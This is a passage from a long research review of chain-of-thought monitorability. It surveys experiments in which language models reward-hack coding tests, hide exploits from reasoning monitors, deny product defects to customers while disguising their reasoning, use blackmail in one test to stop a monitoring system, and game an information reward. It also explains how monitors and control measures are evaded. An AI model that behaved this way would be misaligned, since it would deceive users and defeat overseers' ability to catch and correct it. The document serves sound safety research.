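UK AISI consider several explanations for the silent cheating. One is that the starting model strongly tends to write earnest attempts at the problem, perhaps because of earlier training on correct solutions. That could explain why Qwen's reasoning was mostly unfaithful even without the KL penalty, but it doesn't explain the results for Olmo-32B, whose reasoning usually matched its cheating when there was no penalty.

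A second explanation is habit. The same three exploits worked on every problem, so a model could memorise one and submit it each time without thinking about the task. UK AISI reject this as the main cause, again because Olmo-32B described its exploits when trained without a KL penalty. That evidence is inconclusive, because a model can describe an action it would have taken anyway.

A reader of the March study ran a small test on one of the published models, deleting its reasoning entirely and letting it continue to an answer. The model cheated in 20 out of 20 attempts. It did badly at solving the problems without its reasoning, but still implemented the exploit correctly. This confirms that the model didn't need written reasoning to carry out the exploit, though the test doesn't show whether it was repeating a memorised exploit or working something out internally.

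The third candidate is internal reasoning. UK AISI argue that a model that privately reasoned its way to each exploit should carry the behaviour into new situations more than a model that had memorised one. They tested for misalignment in scenarios such as one where the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a colleague to expand its own role. But the models whose reasoning was faithful had about three times the misalignment rate of those that cheated silently.

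That threefold difference appeared both in models trained without a KL penalty and in models trained with the penalty plus the reward for faithfulness, so it does not depend on removing the penalty. An earlier set of runs with Olmo-32B is consistent with this. With one style of prompt, average misalignment was 8.6% without a KL penalty and 4.4% with a β of 0.1. UK AISI suggest that a model that writes about cheating before it cheats may learn a more general lesson than one that just repeats a trick. If so, developers might have to choose between keeping cheating visible in the reasoning and limiting how far it generalises to other misbehaviour.

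However, Golechha and colleagues warn in their March study that misalignment could be harder to detect in a model whose reasoning doesn't discuss its goals. The omissions that hide the exploit from a monitor could therefore also lower the model's misalignment score. That would weaken the argument against internal reasoning, which relies on those scores.

UK AISI favour a fourth explanation, suppression, in which the model would have written about the exploit but the KL penalty made those words less likely. Two results support this. Unfaithful reasoning dropped when the penalty covered only the code, and the reasoning drifted much less from the starting model's text in silent runs than in runs that rewarded faithfulness.

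Suppression explains at most about half of the effect, judging by the runs that left the reasoning unconstrained. It works best when combined with habit, because training would keep the words if the exploit failed without them. Some of the rest of the effect may come from the prompts, which told the models not to cheat. The Qwen models in the Meta and Duke experiments hid nearly all their cheating under similar instructions without a KL penalty.

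Much therefore depends on how many exploits a model can find without writing anything. UK AISI asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini to find exploits in several collections of tasks with known loopholes, without reasoning first. They almost always found one. The researchers note that these models would not normally cheat on such tasks, because of their safety training, so the test measured ability rather than inclination. It also doesn't show that the models devised the exploits themselves, since they may already have known them.

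### Early exploits that involve no talk of cheating

In the worked example from the theory section, stated exploits outnumbered silent ones by nine to one before RL. A later study by EleutherAI gives some idea of how realistic that ratio is. The researchers wanted to estimate how often a model would cheat when cheating was still too rare to count. They used ordinary finetuning, not RL, to train GPT-OSS-20b on examples of 14 kinds of exploit, and tracked how often it used 10 others. Each problem contained a hint about its loophole.

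Their method assumed that a model would usually reason about an exploit before using it. They finetuned a copy of the model to cheat, took the opening words of the copy's reasoning, and let the original model continue from there. To correct for having put those words in its mouth, they weighted each successful exploit:

estimate = average of (1 if the attempt cheats, otherwise 0) × p/q

where p is the probability that the original model would have written the opening itself, and q is the probability that the copy would. If the original model would write an opening once in a million attempts and the copy once in a hundred, each exploit that follows counts for only 0.0001.

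At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about three exploits in a billion attempts, while counting actual attempts gave about three in ten thousand. The estimates stayed 100 to 100,000 times too low through the early checkpoints and became roughly accurate only when cheating was already common. The trend in the estimates correctly predicted which exploits the model would pick up, but mainly by distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other things, which is much easier than predicting the course of an RL run.

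The early failure came from exploits that EleutherAI describe as looking accidental, in which harmless reasoning happened to end in code that fooled the checker. The researchers searched the reasoning behind exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At one early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 35 of 56 exploits contained none of these words. Later, when the model was cheating in about 7% of its attempts, only 32 of 192 lacked them.

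If RL began from a mixture like the early one, a penalty on stated plans would apply to few of the exploits. If 3% of attempts in the worked example were stated exploits and 7% were silent ones, instead of 9% and 1%, the same formula gives a reduction in cheating only from about 94% of attempts to about 91%. The word search may have missed plans that were worded differently, and a different model could start with a different mixture.

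### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation prompting most effective against emergent misalignment. It involves telling the model during training that an undesired behaviour is acceptable. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission is less likely to become one that breaks rules more generally. The method is not meant to prevent the cheating itself, and can speed it up in practice. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that it only partially protects against reward hacking in RL.

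Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from requests to cheat to warnings against cheating. The model learned to cheat with all six, and learned soonest when the prompt asked it to. In two of the tests, misalignment was highest with the permissive prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. The differences were small and uncertain, and the researchers say they can't conclude much from them.

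Permission to cheat had a clearer effect on whether models admitted cheating. In the Meta and Duke experiments, models acknowledged 91–99.9% of cheats in their reasoning when the prompt asked them to cheat or said that only passing the tests mattered. For three of the four models, this rate was far higher than when the prompt told them not to cheat. Permission therefore seems to keep exploits visible to a monitor, while models told not to cheat often still use exploits in their code without mentioning them in their reasoning. These runs had no KL penalty, and they tested permission for exploits that the prompt itself described.

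It is less clear why inoculation works when it does. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites research that attributes part of inoculation's effect to training with any fixed prompt, because the model may associate what it learned with that prompt and behave differently without it. It also cites research which found that sentences similar in form to an inoculation prompt could later trigger misalignment, even if they meant the opposite.

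### Documents that approve of cheating

If permission in a prompt can limit the damage, developers might prefer to put it in the training text, where it would also apply during later training that they don't control. Jose and Stastny tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They generated about 56,000 documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix faulty tests. One was a magazine article from an imagined 2035 about how the field had learned to welcome exploits. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on an equal mixture of these documents and ordinary pretraining text.

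The documents had the intended effect on every measure of belief tested. The model described reward hacking favourably and maintained that view in debates and when challenged in the prompt. It also judged its own cheating less harshly than the original model did.

Jose and Stastny then trained the model with RL on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered so that a correct solution could not pass. The prompts hinted at the available exploits. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so in nearly all their attempts, with or without the documents, but the documents made them learn to cheat sooner and more reliably. In nearly every run with the documents, the model was cheating after 10 to 15 steps.

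The approving documents did not prevent emergent misalignment and appear to have made it worse. Cheating models' combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with training on the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without it. These ranges don't overlap, but each condition had only four or five runs. Inoculation prompts in the same environment kept scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

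Part of the gap existed before RL, because the documents had already raised the model's score on one test, in which it could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. When that test is excluded, RL raised the score from 0.298 to 0.432 for the model with the documents and from 0.265 to 0.298 for the model without them. So most of the remaining gap arose while the models were learning to cheat.

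Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an association between reward hacking and bad character that the model already had from pretraining. To check whether documents could influence later training, they wrote another 19,000 or so linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. The original model showed no sign of making that connection. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions much more often. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had this effect alone. Documents could apparently create a new association that RL then brought out, but couldn't override an existing one.

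Jose and Stastny tested one model on one set of tasks, and they trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They also used only 200 million tokens, while pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions, so a larger or better-designed collection might succeed. Developers who hope to correct what pretraining taught a model about cheating face a more immediate difficulty, because the model's own answers suggested that the correction had worked.

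## Experiments that leave the reasoning ungraded or reward it for being informative

Developers who want to keep a model's reasoning readable have two main alternatives to penalising bad thoughts. They can grade only what the model submits, or they can reward reasoning that is informative about the output, whatever it reveals. In most of the experiments below, the model either came across the exploit during its task or learned it from a prompt or a short finetuning run. One experiment used synthetic documents, which are closer to pretraining.

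### How a penalty on outputs reaches the reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that ungraded reasoning might stay informative because RL that never penalizes a model's thoughts teaches it to treat its chain of thought as private. The thoughts that help the model score well should remain in the text.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes two ways a penalty on outputs can change the reasoning even when the reasoning isn't graded. First, the same network writes both, so training it to write innocent-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look innocent too. Second, the reasoning comes before the output and influences it. Reasoning about reading the answer from the checking script makes the output more likely to mention the script and be penalised, so training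 makes that reasoning less likely.

The main test gave Qwen3-8B a text puzzle and access to a terminal. The model submitted its answer through a Python script. The researchers had randomised the correct answer, so the model could only succeed reliably by reading it from the script, and high scores meant that it was cheating. Reading a file takes an ordinary command that the model surely knew from pretraining, but the researchers didn't study where it got the idea to read the script. In some runs, they penalised outputs that contained the word "verifier", their name for the script. In others, they penalised outputs that a language model judged to mention reading the script's code. They ran the same checks on the reasoning but never penalised it.

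With the word penalty, the model stopped using the word in its reasoning while earning nearly the full reward. With the judge, the detection rate for the reasoning was about 0.06, compared with 0.17 in runs without a penalty. These figures are averages over ten runs.

An earlier write-up, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), shows how the reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, changed during training. Early on, the reasoning mentioned that the script gave the answer as 7. Later, the model worked through the puzzle again without mentioning the script. The judge's penalty lowered the pass rate to 82.6%, compared with 93.8% without it. But one run that lasted four times as long reached 87%, and its reasoning almost never mentioned the code.

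In a comment on the research note, Rohin Shah, one of the MONA researchers, listed several caveats, including that the exploit needed little or no reasoning and that, with only one task, the model could learn habits specific to it. The note's researchers agreed, but replied that they had found the effect without much searching. The word penalties were the first they tried, and the judge took only a few attempts to set up. The caveat about little or no reasoning may apply equally to exploits known from pretraining.

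Another task provides weaker evidence. The researchers asked a model to factor the derivative of a polynomial and penalised it for writing out the expanded derivative in its output. The expanded derivative then disappeared from the reasoning as well. In the discussion under *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, a post summarising the paper, one of the researchers conceded that this was not obfuscation. The unwanted behaviour was writing the expression, and the model had stopped doing it.

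### Keeping the penalty away from the thoughts

The researchers tried two countermeasures. In "mind and face", one model writes the reasoning and another writes the output, so a penalty on the output doesn't directly train the model that does the thinking. "Reward targeting" changes the training update to

update = r_task · g_thoughts + (r_task + r_penalty) · g_output

Here g_thoughts and g_output are the changes to the network that would make those thoughts and that output more likely. Ordinary training multiplies both by the total reward. Suppose two attempts succeed and earn 1 point each, but one mentions the script in its reasoning and then in its output, and loses 0.5 points for the output. Ordinary training strengthens that attempt's thoughts half as much as the other's, while reward targeting strengthens both attempts' thoughts equally.

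The two countermeasures worked best together. In the terminal task with the word penalty, the detection rate for the reasoning rose from about zero to about 0.85, and the model still earned nearly full reward. With the judge, the detection rate rose from 0.06 to 0.21, slightly above the rate without any penalty, and the average training reward rose from 0.45 to 0.53.

The countermeasures did much worse on a third task, in which Qwen3-4B answered questions with the help of a hint that gave away a randomised answer. With both in use, mentions of the hint stayed about as common as without a penalty, but the training reward fell almost to zero. That reward combines correct answers with penalties, so it could have fallen because the model stopped using the hint or because it kept mentioning the hint in its output. Running two models also takes more computation, which the researchers put at no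 more than twice the usual amount. In the earlier terminal experiments, it made training 30% longer.

Even when the countermeasures worked, they only made the cheating visible. The model still had to read the script to pass, and the reward did not discourage reading it.

RL on outcomes doesn't always make reasoning less informative. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes earlier results as inconsistent, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* finds that monitorability can improve early in such training. The improvement depends strongly on how varied the training data is and whether it includes instruction-following tasks. Leaving the reasoning ungraded therefore avoids one source of pressure but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will stay informative.

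### Measuring what the reasoning reveals

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt x, reasoning z and output o, the relevant quantity is

I(O; Z | X) = average of log [ π(o | x, z) / π(o | x) ]

The top of the fraction is the output's probability given the prompt and the reasoning, and the bottom is its probability given the prompt alone. Suppose half of a coding agent's attempts to fix a bug end in one particular repair and half in an early exit. If the reasoning always shows which will follow, it raises the output's probability from 0.5 to 1, and the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If the reasoning is the same discussion of the bug in every attempt, the mutual information is zero.

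In their February 2026 paper, Anwar and colleagues turned this into a reward. They estimated the fraction's denominator by averaging the output's probability after the reasoning from each of 16 attempts at the same task. An attempt therefore scores well if its output is likely after its own reasoning and unlikely after the others'. They divided the result by the output's length, scaled and capped it, and added it to the other rewards.

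For comparison, they also rewarded the model directly for making the monitor accurate. The model gained a point when the monitor's verdict was right and lost one when the verdict was wrong. This requires labels showing when the model cheated, which the information reward doesn't need. The information reward also doesn't depend on a particular monitor's judgement.

However, the information may concern the wrong thing. If Y is whether the model cheated, the total splits into two parts:

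I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part is information about cheating, and the second is information about the rest of the output, such as which variable names the program will use. Only the first helps a monitor that looks for cheating. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can improve the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)), so if I(Y; Z | X) is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. Reasoning could therefore earn a large information reward from the second part without helping a monitor catch exploits.

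The effects of rewarding accuracy are also hard to measure. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested several training methods, including RL with monitor-based rewards. Its two measures of monitorability generally improved, but they sometimes led to different conclusions on individual tasks.

### Adding information to the reward

Anwar and colleagues added the information reward to the three tests described earlier, in which a penalty on reasoning about cheating had failed. On the Python problems, the model unlearned its cheating during training. On the mathematics questions, where any negative number passed, cheating never became established. In the Lean translations, cheating became less common but did not disappear. In the first two tests, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the researchers rewarded accuracy directly.

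Of the three tests, the Python one is the closest to an imported exploit. The finetuning that introduced the cheat had used only code, with no reasoning, so the model had learned to write the cheat without stating that it would. The information reward also kept cheating low in two models from other families, though one needed a much larger scaling factor.

The formula from the theory section suggests why the combination can work when neither part does alone. In the coding agent example, suppose the monitor subtracts 1 point for stated exploits, and the agent gains 0.5 points whenever its reasoning matches what it does. Honest work and stated exploits earn the 0.5 points, but silent exploits do not.

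| Added to the test reward | Honest | Stated exploit | Silent exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.3% | 84.3% | 9.4% |
| Monitor's penalty | 38.7% | 3.5% | 57.8% |
| Information bonus | 6.9% | 92.3% | 0.8% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.5% | 10.1% |

The bonus alone makes nearly all the cheating visible but hardly reduces it, much like UK AISI's reward for faithfulness. When the bonus and penalty are combined, an exploit earns less than honest work whether or not the agent states it, because honest work gets the bonus without the penalty.

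A real information reward varies in size, though. If all 16 attempts exit early, an early exit is equally likely given any attempt's reasoning, so an agent that admits what it is doing earns nothing extra. The reward is therefore weakest for an exploit that works everywhere and that the model already uses every time. But it also doesn't reinforce such an exploit, while a repair that follows from its own reasoning can still earn a reward. This may help explain why cheating fell in the experiments, although Anwar and colleagues did not test this.

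A better monitor can also help prevent cheating. When the researchers replaced the monitor for the mathematics questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and carefully adjusted its instructions, the penalty alone kept cheating low in two of three runs. In the third, the model came to cheat on nearly every attempt, and the monitor did not detect it. Adding the information reward kept cheating near zero in all three runs.

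### Repairing a model that already hides its cheating

The February experiments used the information reward to prevent obfuscation. In October, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reward could also reverse existing obfuscation. The paper applied the reward in a separate training stage, with no reward for passing tests and no verdicts from a monitor.

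This version capped the reward within each group of attempts to concentrate on the least informative reasoning. It let the reasoning change freely but limited how far the model's outputs could depart from what the starting model would have written *after the same reasoning*. Without that limit, a model could raise its score by giving its thoughts new, private meanings.

The researchers distinguish two ways this can help. In revelation, the model keeps cheating but starts to mention it in its reasoning. In replacement, the model shifts to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour. They began with a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had learned, on the Python problems, to hide its cheating from a monitor.

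| Training stage | Attempts that cheated | Attempts that solved the problem | Cheats flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Information reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the limit, unflagged cheats fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. For example, one problem asked for the smallest number in a list. The repaired model's reasoning described using Python's min function, but its program returned stored answers for the two lists in the visible tests. Without the limit, the model cheated less but often wrote incorrect programs.

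A further test swapped the two models' reasoning. When the original model wrote code from the repaired model's reasoning, it solved 47.6% of the problems, almost as many as the repaired model did on its own. The repaired model solved only 10.8% when given the original's reasoning. So the repair mostly replaced the reasoning that led to cheating, and apparently left the habit of writing bad code after that reasoning. A model repaired this way may still know the exploit and return to it if later training brings the old reasoning back.

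### Concealment learned from documents

The October study also included a model that learned its behaviour from synthetic documents. In a setting designed by Haskins and colleagues, the model handles customer service for an invented company, NovaTech. It receives internal records of product defects, and a customer asks whether a particular defect is known. One set of documents taught GPT-OSS-120B to conceal defects. A second set said that a monitor reads the chain of thought and threatened a shutdown if the monitor found signs of concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no RL had put pressure on the reasoning.

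Before this training, the model disclosed 98.8% of the defects. Afterwards, it denied them outright in 55.6% of cases, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught 39.5% of those denials. In one case, the model noted in its reasoning that internal reports confirmed a privacy leak, then concluded that the "public-facing" answer was no because the company had published no advisory. Knowledge acquired from text had changed what the model's reasoning revealed before any training graded that reasoning.

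After 700 steps with the information reward, denials fell to 24.5% and the monitor caught 93.1% of them, so unflagged denials fell from roughly a third of cases to under 2%. Most of the denials became disclosures, which is replacement, and the rest became much easier to detect, which looks like revelation. A reward for longer reasoning mainly made the model refuse to answer.

This is the most encouraging result here for behaviour learned from text, but it is clearly limited. Denials fell to 14.1% by step 500 before rising again, and the two runs differed considerably at the end. The researchers couldn't reproduce the starting behaviour in two other models. Qwen3-32B learned to conceal defects but not to disguise its reasoning, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't learn to conceal defects at all. The experiment also concerned lying to customers rather than exploiting a test. The repair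 stage didn't reward the lies, whereas an exploit in a coding task would keep earning reward. Anwar and colleagues say further work must establish whether the gains persist under continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

### Earning the information reward without being readable

An obvious way to game the reward is to copy the answer into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found no such gaming in their main February experiments, but that may have been because the prompts didn't describe the reward. So they trained GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science questions with two prompts that did. One said that the evaluator favoured reasoning from which the model's answer could be predicted. The other explained the estimate and how to exploit it.

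The share of reasoning texts that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1% with the first prompt and to 26.0% with the second. A judge found explicit attempts at gaming in only about 1% of cases with either prompt, and the researchers concluded that the copying did not meaningfully raise the information estimate. That conclusion seems a little generous for the first prompt. Its estimate was about 26% higher than the standard prompt's, while the score for how fully the reasoning explained the answer fell from 3.81 to 3.52 out of 4.

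Their main reply is that copying doesn't help when several attempts reach the same answer, because the answer is then predictable from the other attempts' reasoning too. In the October study, they also deleted copied answers from the reasoning before the monitor read it. The monitor did almost as well, so copying doesn't explain the improvements they measured.

A reward that is too strong can cause other problems. On the Python problems, when the researchers set a high cap on the information reward for a 3-billion-parameter model, its reasoning became very simple. The model often failed even to write code that cheated successfully, though it still scored well on information. The researchers had to tune the reward for each model.

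A private code is harder to rule out, because the February reward measures how informative the reasoning is to the model that wrote it. Anwar and colleagues designed a test to provoke such a code, rewarding models both for solving simple equations correctly and for making a monitor expect wrong answers. Without the information reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct left steps out of its reasoning. The monitor rejected nearly all of this reasoning, although about 60% of the answers were right.

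With the information reward, five runs of the same model had three different outcomes. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and solved nearly every equation with readable reasoning. In three, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes that it then ignored in its final answer. In the last, it wrote text that the monitor couldn't interpret and got by far the highest information score. It failed at the equations in that run, so the text was of little practical use, but the result shows that the score can be highest when the reasoning is least readable.

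The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could fool the monitor and still solve the equations. Adding the information reward helped, but the monitor still rejected about 80% of the model's reasoning. The reward almost fully restored the monitor's accuracy only when the researchers also told the monitor to allow for missing steps. They suggest measuring the information with a different model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, so that a code understood only by the model that writes it would earn no reward. They did not try this, and expect it to make the information harder to estimate and the training harder to run.

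## Tests of what finished models leave unwritten

In the theory section's worked example, silent early exits always succeeded, and they ended up as 58% of attempts despite the penalty on stated ones. By the same formula, they would end up as about 10% if they succeeded half the time, and about 1.5% if they succeeded one time in ten. Tests of how much finished models can do without writing out their reasoning therefore give some idea of how much supervising written steps can prevent. Most of these tests use ordinary questions and puzzles rather than exploits, so they are only indirect evidence about what a model learned about cheating in pretraining.

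### Slipping a hint into the question

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), models typically disclosed a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it. RL that rewarded only outcomes made their reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

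Chen and colleagues also studied exploits learned in RL, and found that models left them out of their reasoning even though no monitor had penalised mentioning them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this can happen: RL makes models rely more on hints in their prompts, but they don't disclose that reliance proportionally more often. The models in Chen and colleagues' experiment took the exploits from their prompts, so it doesn't test knowledge from pretraining. The result is still consistent with the planted-document experiments, where two models hid nearly all their cheating before any monitor was part of the reward.

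Models sometimes change their answers at random, which can distort a hint test. Suppose a model first chose B, and the hint favours C. With the hint added, it switches to C in 12% of cases, but also to A in 4% and to D in 4%. Random switching probably explains about 4 of the 12 points for C. Counting those cases as hidden use of the hint would overstate how often the model conceals the hint's influence. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filter that makes such estimates more robust when noise dominates.

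Researchers can also tamper with the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the chain of thought, or paraphrased it, and checked whether the model's predictions changed. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, they found that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models, and that models varied widely in how much they relied on what they had written. Another method erases the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters. In experiments on four models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, erasing key steps could change the answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* presents this as evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but I would read it as evidence of faithful reasoning, since a step whose removal changes the answer presumably helped produce it.

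*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses a setting closer to the coding agent. A model receives buggy code and the visible tests, and earns its reward if the code it returns passes them. It can cheat by returning a lookup table of the expected answers while its chain of thought describes a genuine analysis of the bug. The researchers measure how many solutions are lookup tables, and how many of those come with reasoning that also contains the lookup code. They get both figures by simple pattern matching, which could miss a model that describes its plan in words, so they also use a language model as a judge.

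### Reasoning that the task requires

A model needs almost no reasoning to copy a hinted answer, so it can write any plausible argument for that answer. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish reasoning that merely justifies an answer from reasoning that the task requires. They found that harder tasks force models to reveal more, since a model can't leave out written steps that it needs to reach a result.

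*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes other research with similar findings. Written reasoning influenced the answer more when problems needed more computation, and in models tuned specifically for reasoning. Larger models without that tuning tended to bypass their own reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction for reward hacking. Models often reveal their intent when an exploit needs many steps and a lot of exploration, but they often use more direct exploits without mentioning them.

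The low disclosure rates in hint tests are therefore a reasonable warning about simple exploits such as the early exit, but they provide little evidence about elaborate ones.

OpenAI built a broader set of tests, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, for *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). They measure monitorability directly, and they come in three kinds:

- An intervention test changes something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint. The monitor has to work out from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
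- A process test uses a task with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that yields only to certain theorems. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test uses something that researchers can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats. The monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

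The main score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 90% of cheating attempts and clears 80% of honest ones scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags every attempt or none scores zero, because one of its rates is zero.

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models of the time fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one limited to actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor, as the work of Emmons and colleagues would suggest. Scruples, which tests whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear, was a clear exception. Monitorability there was very low, perhaps because flattering someone takes little reasoning.

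The researchers also tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's large RL runs. It rose early on and then changed little. Two runs are too few to establish whether RL reduces monitorability, and OpenAI warns that much larger runs might still do so.

To study the effect of pretraining, researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then trained them all with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the performance of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. A developer who chose the smaller model would have to pay for the extra computation or accept slightly lower performance. The researchers trained each model only once,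 and the medium-sized one departed noticeably from the trend.

Some of what a model leaves unwritten can be recovered afterwards. The researchers asked follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and let a monitor read the new reasoning. This helped most when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it, so the models apparently disclosed less to the user than in their reasoning. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and the models were not under pressure to hide their reasoning about the follow-up questions.

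None of the three kinds of test shows where a model learned an exploit. A monitor could do well on all three and still miss a familiar shortcut that the model can use without reasoning about it.

### Following instructions about the reasoning

Even when a task requires written reasoning, a model might choose its words so that a monitor misses something. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested a simpler version of this skill. Its more than 13,000 tasks paired benchmark problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain relevant words.

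In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Lee, He and colleagues gave 13 models instructions about how to reason, such as to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". The models obeyed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often understood the request, noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking it, and went on breaking it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled its reasoning in 2.7% of cases and its final output in 61.9%.

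Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and additional RL reduced it. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the score fell more than tenfold during RL on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automatic search found prompts that gave models more control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

This result is reassuring about deliberate concealment but less so about obfuscation caused by training, which can happen even if a model has almost no control over its reasoning within a single attempt. OpenAI cautions that a low score doesn't guarantee monitorability, because direct pressure on the reasoning could still reduce it.

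The low scores soon rose. Forkast, a trade news site, reports 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) confirms that Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, with Astra less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

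OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That fits the distinction Emmons and colleagues drew.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) reported that RL and training on model-generated text can increase control over the chain of thought, whereas the March finding was that RL reduces it. The largest drop in March came from a small model trained only on mathematics, so whether RL increases or reduces control probably depends on what it rewards and which model it starts from.

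### Solving problems with nothing written

Pachocki and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, also studied how much models can do when they write no reasoning at all. They found that this ability improves as the base model, meaning the model after pretraining, gets a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each correct next token)

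If a model gives every correct next token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4.

A plausible reason for the link is that a model cannot write out intermediate steps during pretraining. It has to predict the next token of someone else's text, and if that text states a problem and then gives the answer, a model that can work out the answer internally will predict it better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link and called on all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

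Pretraining supplies knowledge about exploits, and as it improves, it also makes models better at acting without written reasoning. Even if a developer removed every description of exit(0) from the training text, better pretraining could still make the model harder to supervise through its reasoning.

Pachocki and colleagues found that some changes to a network's architecture have a similar effect. Astra reportedly uses one such design, a looped transformer, which runs information through some of the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. This adds computation to each token that doesn't appear in the text. Pachocki and colleagues call unwritten ability and control over the reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but based on both, they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

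The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues described how AI systems might become harder to monitor, partly because models might no longer need to write down their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

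One of the institute's measurements used mathematics problems, rated by the estimated time a strong student competitor would need to solve them. Without writing any steps, Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed at most about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Astra itself answers far more quickly than these times.

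*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate estimate from 37 benchmarks that cover much more than mathematics. The researchers told Astra to make its answer the first token of its reply and checked that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. They estimate that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would take, is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. Their earlier median forecast was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

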